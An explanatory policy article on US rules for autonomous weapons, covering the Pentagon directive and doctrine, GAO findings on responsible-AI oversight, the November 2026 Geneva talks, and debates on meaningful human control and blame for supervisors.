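On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and there was no public sign of a revised directive by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, describes the timetable for a new command for drones and other autonomous systems but doesn't mention a new version of the directive. The 2023 text therefore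 appears to remain in force, though the Pentagon may have revised it without publishing the result, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

The memorandum calls for AI that is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. Unlike the directive's definition of a supervised weapon, this definition doesn't specify how soon the correction must take effect.

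Outside experts have proposed different changes. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system itself. This would bring more of the important decisions under review, because software can narrow the choice of target long before a missile is launched. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Pentagon what safeguards protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and how it would stop enemies from manipulating weapons into hitting friendly troops. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks an update makes sense but that its value depends on its content, while Nguyen wants Congress to write the revised rules into law. A Senate committee has already approved rules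 on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The April doctrine on how American forces choose what to attack anticipates looser supervision. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, it describes current practice as human-in-the-loop but expects "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is human-on-the-loop control. The doctrine also says that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

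When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine and the reply don't necessarily conflict, because the doctrine describes the future and the reply describes the present. The promise also covers only decisions that somebody classes as critical. The reply is harder to reconcile with the supervised defensive weapons that the directive already permits, unless "AI" excludes conventional software like the Patriot's.

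The doctrine also warns against relying on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for the results. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and four said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But a system that passes every check at delivery can fail them later if the software changes or the staff lose practice, and only monitoring would reveal this.

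The office responsible for those principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 steps in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete.

### How much control over weapons is enough

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want it to require meaningful human control, a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 popularised from 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition. Most versions require the person to understand what the weapon will do, to limit where, when and against what it operates, and to be able to intervene in time.

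A main concern about autonomous weapons is that the person who activates one may not know what it will hit, or when and where. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the existing laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, and that a person can hardly make those judgements about an unknown target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the campaign Stop Killer Robots want to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects people can't predict or control, and to restrict the rest.

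The United States lets the required degree of human control depend on context. A ship under missile attack and a drone over a city need different arrangements, and a single rule could be too strict for one or too loose for the other. Critics reply that a government can call almost any arrangement "appropriate" if it also decides what the word means. "Meaningful" has the same weakness, and the two terms are equally ambiguous, according to Just Security. The six checks could make either word more specific, for example by requiring a measured miss rate for each type of mission. The more important disagreement is about whether any weapons should be banned and whether governments should judge their own compliance.

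Those who favour looser supervision argue that forces that wait for people will lose to forces that don't. This is persuasive for missile defence, where the directive already allows the machine to act first, but much less so for a strike that staff have spent a day planning, where a few minutes of human review does little harm. Speed also doesn't make a machine's judgement more accurate. The AI company Anthropic, whose software the Pentagon was using on its classified networks, fell out with the department partly over the reliability of AI. NDTV reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and wanted people to make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted to use the software for all lawful purposes, and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

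### The Geneva talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that also covers mines and blinding lasers. Before its Seventh Review Conference, government experts had agreed on elements of possible rules but not on whether they should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports.

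The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will develop an international instrument over the next two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Governments did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

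About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia's procedural objections had also caused several formal meetings to be cancelled that week. Although Ukraine is developing autonomous interceptors, LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that it was among the countries that supported or would accept a binding protocol.

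InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want governments to be ready to try a process that doesn't need consensus. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions came about that way. They bind many countries, but the United States, Russia and Israel never joined either. Those three would probably stay out of a similar treaty on autonomous weapons too, at least initially.

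### Blaming a person who could not have acted

A supervisor who had no real chance to prevent an accident may still be held responsible for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the supervisor absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the operators at Three Mile Island.

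A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. An Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at her phone. The software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking during automated driving and had cut the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

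US investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact, so this driver, unlike the operators in Elish's purest cases, could have acted. But they also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent complacency. The company had assigned one person to spend hours watching a machine that usually worked, a task that decades of research had shown people do badly.

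In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes flawed software seem acceptable. He would require agencies, before they adopt a system, to produce evidence that the oversight works and then submit the proposal to public review.

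Green was writing about government decisions, where an official may never learn that a recommendation was wrong. A plant operator usually finds out within minutes and can learn from mistakes more easily, so Green's conclusion may apply less strongly to physical processes. It probably applies fully to a distant air strike, where nobody may check who was killed. His demand for evidence is reasonable in either case, and seeded faults are one way to meet it.

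Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers should regulate the whole human-machine system instead of adding a person and assuming this fixes the machine. They list nine roles the person might have, including correcting errors, taking over after a failure, slowing the process down and being accountable, and want lawmakers to specify which ones they intend. Correcting errors requires time and information, and preventing escalation requires permission to wait. A supervisor without these may serve mainly to take the blame.

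Regulating the whole system could spread responsibility so widely that nobody bears it. The chain of command, which both the White House memorandum and Horowitz emphasise, is attractive because it addresses this problem. The two approaches are compatible if people are responsible for the outcomes they had the power to change. A supervisor can answer for ignoring a clear warning, a commander can answer for using the weapon in the wrong place, and the officials who approved the weapon can answer for a design that left the operator too little time.

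Test records can help draw those lines. If four out of ten trained supervisors missed a particular fault during trials, a supervisor who misses it in operation has done nothing unusual, and the organisation knew about the risk when it put the system into service. If 59 supervisors had all caught the fault under similar conditions, there would be much more reason to ask what one who missed it in operation was doing.
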